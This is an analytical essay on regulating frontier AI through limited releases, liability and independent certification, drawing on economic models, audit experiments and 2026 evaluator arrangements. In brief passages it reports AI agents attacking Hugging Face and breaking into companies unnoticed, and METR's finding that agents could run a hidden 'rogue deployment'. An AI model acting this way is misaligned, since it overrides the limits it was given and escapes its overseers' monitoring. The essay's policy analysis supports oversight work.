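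If the harm is known after launch, the regulator can ban the product or allow it in return for a fine. If the harm is unknown, the regulator can investigate or try to ban the product without proof. The regulator cares about consumers and ignores the company's profits, so it tends to be too cautious. Suppose a product is worth 10 to consumers but causes them 12 of harm, and earns the company 5. Society gains 3 from it, but consumers lose 2, so the regulator would ban it. A fine of at least 2, paid to consumers, would persuade the regulator to allow it.

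Fines, bans that don't require proof of harm, and a limited budget for investigations can together lead the regulator to make the best decisions for society. But under such rules, the company has no reason to look for harm itself. If the expected harm is modest, the regulator will allow the product without evidence of the actual harm, so evidence can only bring the company a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator will ban the product unless someone shows that the harm is small enough. The company could produce that evidence, but the fine would then equal its whole profit, so it would gain nothing.

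The government therefore has to accept some bad decisions by the regulator if it wants the company to investigate. It could let the regulator ban products without proof even when the expected harm is small, or limit fines when the expected harm is large so that an honest company keeps some profit.

Figueroa and colleagues find that requiring a company to prove safety before launch can lead to too much investigation. For example, if each extra dollar spent on development raised the chance of success by the same amount, a company that could sell nothing without evidence would spend half its resources looking for harm. Society does better when the party that can investigate at lower cost does most of the investigating, and that party may be the regulator.

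Their case for investigating after launch depends on the generous assumption that the product causes no harm during the investigation. But OpenAI's agents had already attacked Hugging Face by the time anyone connected them to the breach. Their model also covers products that are hard to change, such as asbestos, whereas an AI developer can often add a safeguard. The warning about incentives still applies, because a company that expects only punishment for the problems it finds has a reason not to look for them.

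### Why charging for harm is not enough

Even a developer that would pay for all the harm it caused might release a dangerous AI system if it believed the system was safe. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) includes this kind of disagreement about safety in a model of AI regulation. In this model, a developer can sell to everyone at once or start with a limited group, then expand or withdraw in a second period. Its product may harm people who do not use it.

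Charging the developer for actual harm leads to the best decisions if the developer and the government agree about the risk, but not if the developer is more optimistic. In the withdrawal example, suppose the developer collects 10 from a good product and must pay 30 for a harmful one. It will release the product if it thinks the chance of harm is below 25%. A developer that puts the chance at 10% expects to gain 6 and will release the product, even though a government that puts the chance at 30% expects society to lose 2.

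The government could charge the developer in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. But the developer may also misjudge how much the harm would affect it and how much a trial would be worth, so the right charge depends on what the developer believes. If the government asked about those beliefs, the developer could overstate its worry to pay less.

Guerreiro and colleagues find that a limited release followed by a second decision works better. When the risk is uncertain enough, the government limits the number of first users, then uses the results to decide whether to approve the product for everyone or order its withdrawal. It can do this without knowing what the developer believes.

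The best number of first users is κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α)), up to a maximum of κ. N is the whole population, and κ is the smallest group certain to provide useful information about the risk. α is between zero and one, and is lower when small groups reveal more. Λ measures the expected benefit of that information against the immediate net harm of adding one more user. If α is one half, halving Λ cuts the best number of first users by three quarters, so the trial should shrink quickly as early use becomes more dangerous.

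If nobody can reverse the release, the government has no second decision to make, so it should allow the product only if its expected benefits exceed its expected harm, as in the simple example. Charges for actual harm also fail when the developer cannot pay them in full, even if everyone agrees about the risk, but limited release followed by approval still works.

In an earlier version of the work, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro concluded that neither approval nor liability was sufficient alone, but that compulsory trials combined with liability reached the best outcome if testing was cheap. In the 2026 version, trials and approval are enough without liability, so the case for adding it depends on details of the model that are open to dispute.

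Another weakness is that the model measures a policy's success by the government's beliefs. If the developer is right and the government is too pessimistic, the policy will keep a useful product from most of the people who want it.

### Anthropic's limited release of Mythos

When Guerreiro and colleagues first presented their work, many people doubted that a company would limit a release to learn about risks to society. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Mythos model. Guerreiro and colleagues describe it as exactly the kind of trial their model predicts.

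The example fits only partly. According to Foundation for American Innovation's *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch* (2026), Anthropic said it had held Mythos back because the model's hacking abilities made general release too dangerous. The company already had a good idea of the danger. Giving its partners time to secure their software would also have made sense even if the trial had taught Anthropic nothing new.

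The risk of a trial also depends on who the users are, not only on how many there are. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that harm grows in proportion to the number of users, so a small trial carries a small risk. But one criminal with Mythos could do more damage than thousands of ordinary customers. Limiting the trial to trusted partners reduces that risk but reveals less about how criminals would use Mythos. A regulator could partly fill this gap by paying experts to attack the safeguards during the trial.

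Anthropic also chose the limit and the first users itself. In the model, a developer may run a trial voluntarily if it would suffer enough from the harm, but it will tend to include too many people and expand access too readily afterwards. The Mythos release shows that limited access is practical for a frontier model, but it provides little evidence about how well a government would choose the limit or decide whether to expand access after the trial.

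### Medical devices in Europe and the United States

Medical devices provide evidence because Europe and the United States both check them before sale and can recall them afterwards. Private bodies certify devices in Europe, while in the United States the FDA decides whether they can be sold and has generally required stronger clinical evidence for high-risk devices.

In a cohort study published in the *BMJ* in 2016, Thomas Hwang and colleagues followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices approved in Europe between 2005 and 2010. Of the 232 that reached the European market first or never gained American approval, 62 (27%) later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 (14%) approved first in the United States. After adjustment for differences such as device type and company size, the rate of alerts and recalls was 2.9 times as high in the Europe-first group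 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

This fits the view that a stricter first check prevents some problems that would otherwise lead to recalls. But manufacturers chose where to apply first, and may have taken riskier or less proven devices to Europe because approval was easier there. The adjustments could not remove every such difference. Devices approved first in the United States may also have reached Europe after American doctors had found some of their faults.

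Alerts and recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm, because a recall may be for a minor fault, serious faults may go unnoticed, and closer monitoring will uncover more faults. The study also doesn't compare the injuries with the benefit to European patients who got useful devices sooner. A regulator would need to know both to decide how much testing to require before sale and how much to leave to recalls.

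## Whether certifiers stay honest when developers pay them

In Europe, medical device manufacturers pay the private bodies that certify their devices. Many proposals for certifying AI would work similarly, with the developer choosing and paying an approved auditor. A certifier who refuses a certificate may lose the customer, while one who is too lenient earns the fee and loses business later only if the product fails and people blame the certificate. Private certification therefore depends heavily on how much certifiers fear that later loss.

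### What a certifier stands to lose

Pollrich and Wagner (2013), in *Informational opacity and honest certification*, work out when this fear is strong enough to keep a certifier honest. In their model, a certifier deals with a new producer in each period. Buyers cannot tell a good product from a bad one until they have used it. The certifier charges a fee to test products and publish the results, but it can also secretly sell a top certificate to the producer of a bad one. If buyers discover this, they never trust the certifier again, so it earns nothing more.

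A bad product is worthless without a certificate and sells for v with one, so its producer would pay a bribe of almost v. In practice, the bribe could be a consulting contract. Let π be the certifier's profit per period when it is honest, and let δ be the value it places today on one dollar of income next period. The certifier stays honest only if δ ≥ v/(v + π). If v is 100 and π is 25, δ must be at least 0.8. A certifier with smaller profits has less future profit to lose, so it must value future income more to resist the same bribe.

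In the model, buyers learn the truth immediately after using the product. Pollrich and Wagner do not study longer delays, but the same comparison shows their effect. Suppose the certifier discounts next year's income by 10% and can sell one false pass for 100.

| When a bad product's failure comes to light | Share of false passes ever discovered | Expected loss of future profit | Does the certifier stay honest? |
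|---|---|---|---|
| Within a year | All | 225 | Yes |
| After three years | All | 182 | Yes |
| Within a year | Half | 113 | Yes |
| After three years | Half | 91 | No |
| After ten years | All | 87 | No |

A three-year delay in discovering a false pass would not be enough to make this certifier cheat, nor would a 50% chance of never being caught, but the two together would. The certifier could also sell more false passes during the delay, making cheating even more attractive. Reputation should therefore keep certifiers fairly honest about an AI model's everyday faults, which customers notice within weeks, but it gives them little reason to look hard for a flaw that might cause one disaster in 20 years.

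Pollrich and Wagner's main finding is that a less informative certificate can keep a certifier honest. In the example with v at 100, the certifier could give its top certificate to only two thirds of good products and a second-class certificate to everything else. A quarter of second-class products would then be good, so buyers would pay 25 for one. Every producer would pay a fee of 25, and the certifier would earn as much as before. But it would gain only 75 by selling a top certificate to a bad producer, because it would give up the ordinary fee of 25. The certifier would therefore stay honest with δ as low as 0.75.

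Withholding the top certificate from good products would be hard to defend in practice. But when products vary across several levels of quality, a single pass for everything acceptable has a similar effect, because a bad producer gains less from it than from the highest of several grades. Governments that want AI certifiers to publish detailed safety grades would give those certifiers something more valuable to sell. A plain pass, however, gives developers no reason to do better than the minimum.

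*AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) reviews research on auditors and rating agencies in financial markets. Reputation can fail to keep them honest there because outsiders often cannot tell when an auditor has done a bad job, or because one client's fees are worth more to the auditor than its reputation with all its other clients. An individual partner may also gain by pleasing a client even if the firm suffers later. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so one of them could easily provide a third of a certifier's income.

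### When accuracy drives customers away

Even a certifier that takes no bribes may profit from being less accurate. *Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets* presents a model in which greater accuracy attracts sellers of good products but sometimes repels sellers of bad ones. The certifier's profit can therefore rise with its reputation for accuracy up to a point and then fall.

Suppose six careful developers and four careless ones would each pay 1 for a certificate that impressed customers. A certifier that catches nearly every fault earns 6, because the careless developers expect to fail and don't apply. A certifier that misses some faults can earn 10, provided customers still trust its certificate to some degree. One that passes every developer earns nothing, because customers have no reason to trust its certificate. A certifier therefore profits most by being moderately strict,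 and one that became very strict would have a reason to relax its standards.

In this model, a second certifier improves discipline if each seller hires only one, but competition can make the problem worse if sellers collect several certificates. The model applies most directly to voluntary schemes such as Connecticut's, where a careless developer can avoid a strict certifier. Under a compulsory scheme, the developer would have to hire a certifier but could still look for the one it expected to be most lenient.

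### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence that these incentives matter comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain polluting factories must hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan conducted with the regulator, covering 473 plants. They randomly assigned about half the plants to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

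Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random instead of letting plants choose them. A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee. Independent technical staff then repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants, a procedure known as a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Auditors in the old system reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so skill alone does not explain the difference.

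The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants, compared with plants in the old system. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. This is much stronger evidence than a change in reports alone, which might have shown only that auditors had started reporting truthfully while the plants polluted as much as before.

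Every plant in the new system got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment measured only their combined effect. It can't show whether random assignment would have worked without the back-checks. The separate effect of the accuracy bonuses is also unclear, because they began a year later, when auditors had also had a year to get used to the new system.

The reputation model suggests that back-checks were important because they expose a false report within weeks, even if no one has been hurt. In the example above, rechecking half of all certificates within a year would deter a certifier from selling a false pass for 100. But this works only if whoever hires the auditor wants accurate reports. A factory owner who wants a lenient report might prefer an auditor who had done badly in back-checks.

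Some auditors were accurate even in the old system. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), a companion article by the same economists, found that these auditors seemed to earn more, though the estimates were imprecise, and that their clients received fewer costly penalties from the regulator. Reputation therefore had some value in Gujarat, but not enough to keep most auditors honest.

An AI audit is harder to recheck than a chimney's emissions. A second team with the same version of a model and the same access could repeat the first team's tests, and a large difference in the results would need an explanation. Judgements about whether managers take safety seriously are harder to check, because two honest auditors could interview the same people and disagree.

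### Bond ratings, exhaust tests and trust seals

Evidence from other industries is weaker, because nobody assigned certifiers or payment systems at random, but it helps to separate the effect of paying a certifier from the effect of choosing one. The rating agency Moody's started charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the ratings that both agencies gave to almost 800 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

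When investors paid S&P for its ratings, they were lower than Moody's. Once issuers paid instead, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds with high expected fees or weak credit, where S&P had the most reason to be generous. The higher ratings were not necessarily wrong, since S&P might have been too strict before, but there is no obvious reason why it would have corrected this mainly where the fees were large.

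In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013) studied what happens when customers can choose their certifier, using 28 million vehicle emissions tests from more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Garages could not compete freely on price, so leniency was one of the few ways they could attract customers. The neighbourhoods may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure, but the loss of customers after a failed test is what one would expect if drivers shopped for an easy pass.

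A certificate can also mislead because of who applies for it. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, compared websites with and without the TRUSTe privacy seal, using independent safety ratings based on signs such as spam and harmful downloads. About 5.4% of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. This difference could arise even if the seal made no site behave worse, because the seal was easy to get and dubious sites had more to gain from it than sites people already trusted.

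TRUSTe also promised to recheck its customers every year. In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and 2013, and the company agreed to pay $200,000 to settle the case. Websites kept a seal that implied a recent check when there had been none. A law that requires yearly AI audits could have the same problem unless someone confirms that the auditors have done the work.

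Certifiers who work for the company they certify can feel pressured, as some did at Boeing. The Federal Aviation Administration lets some Boeing employees approve parts of Boeing's aircraft on its behalf. In an internal survey from 2016, 39% of the respondents with this role said they had perceived undue pressure. Congressional investigators published the survey after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. But Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the aircraft's flight-control software, and they could have deceived an outside certifier too.

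### Rating agencies and the private certifiers of AI

Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares IVOs with the rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate bundles of loans, and a bank that could not get the top rating from one agency could try a competitor. An agency that insisted on accuracy would have lost business in a booming market. The penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival.

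Scholl expects IVOs to enforce no more than the government's minimum rules and to compete on speed and price. A licence would not necessarily prevent this, since the rating agencies had government approval too. Like Weil, he doubts that customers will insist on strict testing when outsiders would bear much of the harm.

Fathom's director, Andrew Freedman, accepts much of this argument. He told CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". He wants to separate the company that builds a model, the body that tests it and the body that sets the standard, with licences and conflict-of-interest rules for the testers. Fathom criticises OpenAI's proposal because it would let each developer retain its own auditor without such protections.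 Fathom helped draft the FRONTIER Act, so it is defending a scheme it partly designed.

A licence gives a certifier more to lose, but only if the regulator notices leniency before an accident reveals it. Officials who read only the IVO's own reports would have missed the false readings in Gujarat. They would need to repeat some of the tests themselves or pay a second team to do it.

Scholl rejects random assignment as a cure because it would end the competition that is supposed to make IVOs improve their methods. This is a serious objection in the original voluntary model, but Fathom now wants verification to be compulsory for catastrophic risks, and admits that a competitive market suits voluntary certification better. Where certification is compulsory, the government could assign IVOs at random and give more work to those whose results held up in back-checks. IVOs would then compete on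 accuracy, and developers would have no say in which ones got more work.

### Pooled money and free access

In June 2026, Anthropic called for pooled funding of evaluators and for safeguards against developers shopping for a lenient one, according to Fathom. But in September it said that, for its own first arrangement, it would directly fund the work of embedded staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. It said the work was urgent and no settled funding system existed, but that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources", CNBC reported. Direct funding gives Faculty's staff the conflict of interest that Anthropic wants to remove, though they may still be entirely honest.

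METR refuses money from the companies it evaluates and from their employees, and relies mainly on donations. But it accepts access to their models and a large amount of free use, according to Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR*. A developer could still hurt METR by withdrawing that help.

Evaluators may also have personal ties to the companies. Several of METR's staff, including its founder, used to work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Koivula and Tlaie point out that assessors who come from AI companies may still own shares they cannot yet sell, and that others may hope for a job at a company they assess. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. These precautions take little effort and deal with conflicts that pooled funding would leave in place.

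Control over access, such as OpenAI's limits on which employees its assessors may speak to, is harder to deal with. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases the company can also approve each member of an assessor's team, and that the terms differ by assessor. OpenAI has legitimate secrets to protect, but a company with these powers could exclude the most sceptical investigator or prevent assessors from interviewing the best-informed employee, regardless of who pays for the assessment.

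In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes the terms announced by Apollo Research, one of the four assessors. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, which would at least let readers know that something was missing.

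### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also needs the developer's employees to be willing to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the outside team that investigated the breach of Hugging Face, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor how its agents reason. Balesni said a manager had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations,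 implying that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. Wang, by contrast, said the stated reason for her firing was that she had accessed an executive's email, access she had once needed for her work and had been unable to get removed, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI says all three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described in their public letter, and that the company did not fire them for raising safety concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*). The company told KJZZ that each had violated policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.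 It also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, including continuing to work with outside researchers. METR declined to comment.

Neither side has published evidence that would let an outsider decide between the two accounts. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say specifically what the researchers had done. A company may have good reasons to keep such details private, but its employees then have to guess which of an evaluator's questions they may answer.

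The three researchers said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak openly. Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI did sign an agreement with METR in November, but acknowledged that the work would be narrower than METR had proposed. Pooled fees would not protect employees who fear for their jobs, but a law could protect anyone who gives an authorised auditor relevant information, and require the auditor to keep it confidential.

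### Assigning auditors and pooling their fees

Random assignment and pooled fees did well in Gujarat as parts of a package, and the bond ratings suggest that it matters who pays. But pooled fees could fail if developers still chose their auditors. New York's garages could not compete freely on price, so they had to attract customers in other ways. AI auditors who all received the same fee from a pool would be in a similar position, and their easiest way to attract work would be to give developers less trouble.

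Randomly assigning auditors to developers could help even if developers still paid, provided the fee was fixed in advance and did not depend on the verdict. A strict auditor would not lose the next contract, because the developer would not choose who got it. A developer could still offer an auditor consulting work or a well-paid job later, so both would need limits.

Gujarat had hundreds of plants, while a regulator of frontier AI might have only four auditors to assign to six developers. Each developer would soon meet every auditor and learn which ones were lenient, even if it could not choose between them. A random draw could also send experts on biological weapons to a company whose main risk is hacking. The regulator could hold a separate draw for each speciality if it had enough qualified auditors.

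Someone would also have to control the pool. If the developers ran it jointly, they could cut the budget of an auditor they all disliked. An independent board could set the fee and collect a levy from each developer based on its revenue. Insurers could pay instead, as in Weil's plan for compulsory insurance.

### Rotation and liability for certifiers

Rotation means replacing an auditor after a fixed time, before the auditor becomes too close to the client. Some evidence for it comes from audits of working conditions in factories that supply international brands. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when they had visited the same factory before, and when the factory, rather than the brand buying its goods, paid for the audit. The study was observational, and factories might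 have improved between visits, but such improvement would not easily explain the second finding.

The first finding concerned individual auditors, so it supports rotating the people more than rotating the firm. Rotating people would also suit AI better, because a new firm might need months to understand a developer's systems, while new members could join an existing team gradually. Langenbucher notes that the European Union adopted rotation requirements for some credit ratings in 2013. Rotation conflicts with the most ambitious plans for continuous auditing of AI developers, in which the auditor's main advantage is having watched the company for years.

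Making certifiers liable for bad certificates would give them more to lose. Langenbucher describes a long disagreement among financial lawyers. Some would hold auditors liable only for negligence and otherwise rely on public oversight. Others favour liability without proof of negligence, perhaps capped, because they think the negligence rule failed with the rating agencies. European law makes rating agencies liable only for deliberate or grossly negligent misconduct.

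A small liability can be enough when concern for reputation almost keeps a certifier honest. In the example with a three-year delay and half of all false passes discovered, the certifier expected to lose 91 by selling a pass for 100. Having to pay about 25 on discovery would make it honest. But if only one false pass in 100 were discovered, the payment would have to be about 13,500, or 135 times the bribe. Few evaluators could pay such a large multiple of their fees, and the threat might lead careful evaluators to leave the field.

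Langenbucher concludes that liability without proof of negligence, designed for financial markets, is inadequate for AI certifiers. She would instead set conditions before an audit starts. Certifiers would face accreditation and independence rules modelled on those for Europe's product certifiers, and the client company would have an internal body similar to the audit committee that deals with a firm's accountants. Whether these rules are enough would depend on enforcement, because accredited certifiers still have a reason to be lenient when their customers choose and pay them. An accreditation body could test for leniency by secretly giving several certifiers the same model with a known fault and comparing their verdicts.

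## Whether able certifiers will take part

The measures that keep certifiers honest can also make the work less attractive. Fixed fees and bans on consulting reduce what a certifier can earn, liability increases what it can lose, and a competent organisation can decline the work.

### What a certifier can gain and lose

Suppose a developer pays a certifier $2 million for work that costs the certifier $1.2 million, and the certified product has a 5% chance of later failing publicly. If a failure would cost the certifier L million dollars in damages, legal fees and lost customers, its expected profit is 0.8 − 0.05L million dollars. The certifier will take part only if L is at most 16, meaning a failure would cost it no more than $16 million.

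A later check, when the product has a record of use, might halve the chance of failure, which would double the limit to $32 million. A certifier that would lose $32 million from a failure needs a fee of at least $2.8 million to certify early, but only $2 million to certify later. Early certificates will therefore tend to cost more, or to come from certifiers with less to lose. This advantage disappears if the later check takes much more work. If it costs $1.6 million, the limit falls back to $16 million.

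Full liability for a large disaster would drive away the certifiers most able to pay for it. If a failure caused $1 billion of damage, a certifier able to pay for all of it would need a fee of more than $51 million. A company with only $10 million in assets would still accept $2 million, because it can't lose more than it has. A legal cap on damages would not limit the harm to a well-known firm's reputation.

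A low cap creates another problem. Suppose a careless certifier spends only $0.3 million on the work, and 10% of the products it certifies fail. Careful work is then more profitable only if a failure costs the certifier more than $18 million. At a fee of $2 million, a careful certifier drops out if that loss exceeds $16 million, so no amount of liability both makes care worthwhile and keeps careful certifiers in the market. At a fee of $2.5 million, any loss between $18 million and $26 million does both. Legislators who increase certifiers' liability should therefore expect fees to rise too.

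Nobody knows how large L is in practice. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* reports that the law has hardly begun to settle who pays when an AI system passes an independent evaluation and later causes harm. It argues that this open-ended liability discourages evaluators from entering the field and gives insurers little basis for covering them.

### Rewards that attract careful auditors

A government could add to auditors' fees, but it may not be able to tell which auditors are careful. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) studies this problem. In its model, every AI company must use an auditor. A careful auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time but earns 1 less than a careless auditor, which catches none. Companies see which kind of auditor they have before they decide how safe to be. The model is evolutionary, meaning auditors and companies tend to copy higher-earning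 peers and occasionally try something new.

An unsafe company works s times as fast as a safe one, but with probability r a disaster wipes out its gains. Society is better off with safe companies when s(1 − r) is below 1. Without good auditors, competition leads companies to choose safety only when s(1 − r) is below about one third, because the faster company usually wins the market. The article calls the range between these values the "dilemma zone". For example, if s is 1.5 and r is 0.6, s(1 − r) is 0.6, which is in the zone. A careful auditor can change a company's behaviour in this zone, because a company it catches has to slow to half the speed of a safe one.

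The table shows what an auditor earns per company when companies are safe only if their auditor is careful.

| Government payment | Careful auditor | Careless auditor |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 |
| 1.2 to every auditor | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 1.2 for catching an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
| 1.2 to every auditor, taken back if it misses an unsafe company | 0.2 | 0 |

Paying auditors a flat amount leaves careless work more profitable than careful work. A bounty for catching unsafe companies fails because a careful auditor deters companies from being unsafe and then has none to catch. In the simulations, auditors who were offered bounties stopped investing in good tests, companies in the dilemma zone stayed unsafe, and spending more on bounties did not help.

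Bova and his co-authors recommend the last arrangement, which they call "vigilant" incentives. The payment must be larger than d/(1 − q²), where d is the extra profit from careless work and q is the chance that a careless auditor catches an unsafe company. If d is 1, the payment must exceed 1 when careless auditors catch no unsafe companies, and 1.33 when they catch half.

Even vigilant incentives do not make every auditor careful. Once companies are habitually safe, careless auditors also keep the payment, so some auditors become less careful and unsafe companies return. The payments also had less effect with ten AI companies in the market than with 50, and frontier AI has fewer than ten serious competitors.

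The arrangement depends most on the government finding out what auditors have missed. In the model, it always does. If it discovered only half of the misses, a careless auditor would keep 0.6 on average, three times what a careful one earns, and the payment would have to exceed 2 to make care worthwhile. If it discovered one in ten, the payment would have to exceed 10. Anthropic's AI models broke into three companies months before anyone noticed, so a government would need its own monitoring to make the threat credible.

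Careful auditing can also do harm in this model. In an illustration for language models, Bova and his co-authors set r at 50% and s at 4, so s(1 − r) is 2 and society would rather have the faster, riskier companies. The basic model gives this result because it counts only a disaster's harm to the company responsible. When they include large harms to outsiders, slowing companies unnecessarily is no longer an important concern. Most supporters of AI certification have such harms in mind.

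*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) first applied the model to Clark and Hadfield's regulatory markets, so the warning about bounties covers licensed certifiers as well as auditors. A charity could also accidentally create a bounty by funding evaluators according to how many dangerous models they exposed.

Both versions set what an auditor could earn elsewhere at zero, so they are little help in predicting whether auditors will take part. If a careful auditor could earn 0.5 in another job, the vigilant payment would have to exceed 1.5. The 2024 article also considers fining auditors after a disaster. Large fines eliminate careless auditing in most cases, but they may leave no auditors if careful ones are likely to be fined too.

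### Approvers judged with hindsight

A certifier that does take part may hesitate to approve anything. Malladi (2020), in *Judged in Hindsight*, models a regulator whose decisions politicians, journalists and patient groups will judge once everyone knows how good the product was. The regulator does not know the odds that the product is good, so it tries to keep its worst possible mistake small.

The regulator can approve a product for only part of the market or after a delay. The extent of approval, y, runs from 0 (refusal) to 1 (immediate approval for everyone). Suppose the product might benefit society by as much as 10 or harm it by as much as 30. If it turns out well, critics blame the regulator for the lost benefit, 10(1 − y). If it turns out badly, they blame it for the harm, 30y. The worst-case blame is lowest when y is one quarter, where both amounts equal 7.5. It is 10 if the regulator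 refuses the product and 30 if it approves it fully.

The regulator therefore delays or restricts the product even though it learns nothing by waiting. If it knew the odds and cared only about average quality, it would have no such reason to compromise. If nobody blamed it for refusing good products, it would approve only products that met a standard strict enough that even the worst product that could meet it was at least as good as what people already had.

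Malladi quotes Henry Miller, a former FDA scientist whose team was ready to recommend approving a new insulin after four months. Miller recalled his supervisor objecting that if anything went wrong, people would say they had rushed it. Once companies have submitted all their evidence, FDA reviews have taken anywhere from a week to 82 months. Nearly all drugs that reached this stage were approved. Fear of blame could explain some of the variation in review times, but so could heavy workloads and difficult applications.

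Private certifiers have a reason to be less cautious than the FDA, because they can lose a customer by refusing a product. But random assignment and fixed fees would largely remove that risk. If courts and newspapers still punished false passes, an independent certifier would be in much the same position as Malladi's regulator. A government could discourage excessive caution by checking a sample of refusals as well as approvals and giving less work to certifiers who often refused safe products.

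Malladi also assumes that people eventually learn the product's quality whatever the regulator decides, perhaps because another country approves it. If a developer shelves an AI model after a certifier refuses it, people may never learn that it was safe. The certifier then risks little by refusing, so the strict standard is more likely than partial approval.

A certifier that chose partial approval could limit its certificate to certain uses or a small group of customers. Such limits would often be sensible, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether the certifier had set them to gather evidence or to protect itself. If it had said in advance what evidence would persuade it to approve wider use, that would suggest it was gathering evidence.

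### The evaluators available in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have turned to a handful of small organisations, mostly non-profits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, according to CNBC. METR had about 35 employees in 2026, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers even though it had raised plenty of money. It advertised salaries of up to $503,000, and later secured commitments of about $71 million over six months. If METR had no other costs, that sum could pay about 140 people, four times its staff, the top salary for a year.

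A small group can still examine several developers. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. The companies could decide which confidential evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. The report covered one danger, agents that deliberately cause harm inside an AI company. An audit that also covered theft, biological weapons and governance would need more people with other skills.

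In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team has six people, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters story. That is about a sixth of METR's staff. Teams of that size at six developers would take 36 people, more than METR employed.

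Six people may also be too few for one company. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He would still rather have the six than nobody, but he expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and he notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

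The largest promised investment comes from Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to spend at least $1 billion on building capacity over five years. The combined total is about $400 million a year, far more than any non-profit evaluator is known to have. But the commitment is not binding, and half the money would come from a company under evaluation. If Accenture hired experienced evaluators from METR or Apollo, the total supply of evaluators would not grow.

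### Dependence on developers for access

Even a well-funded evaluator needs a developer's permission to see the developer's models and records. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges argues that METR is too small and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit they are cautious because they hope companies will invite them back.

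Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, NDTV reports.

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | What it can publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | What it needs for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Its findings, without approval, though Anthropic can redact details | None named |
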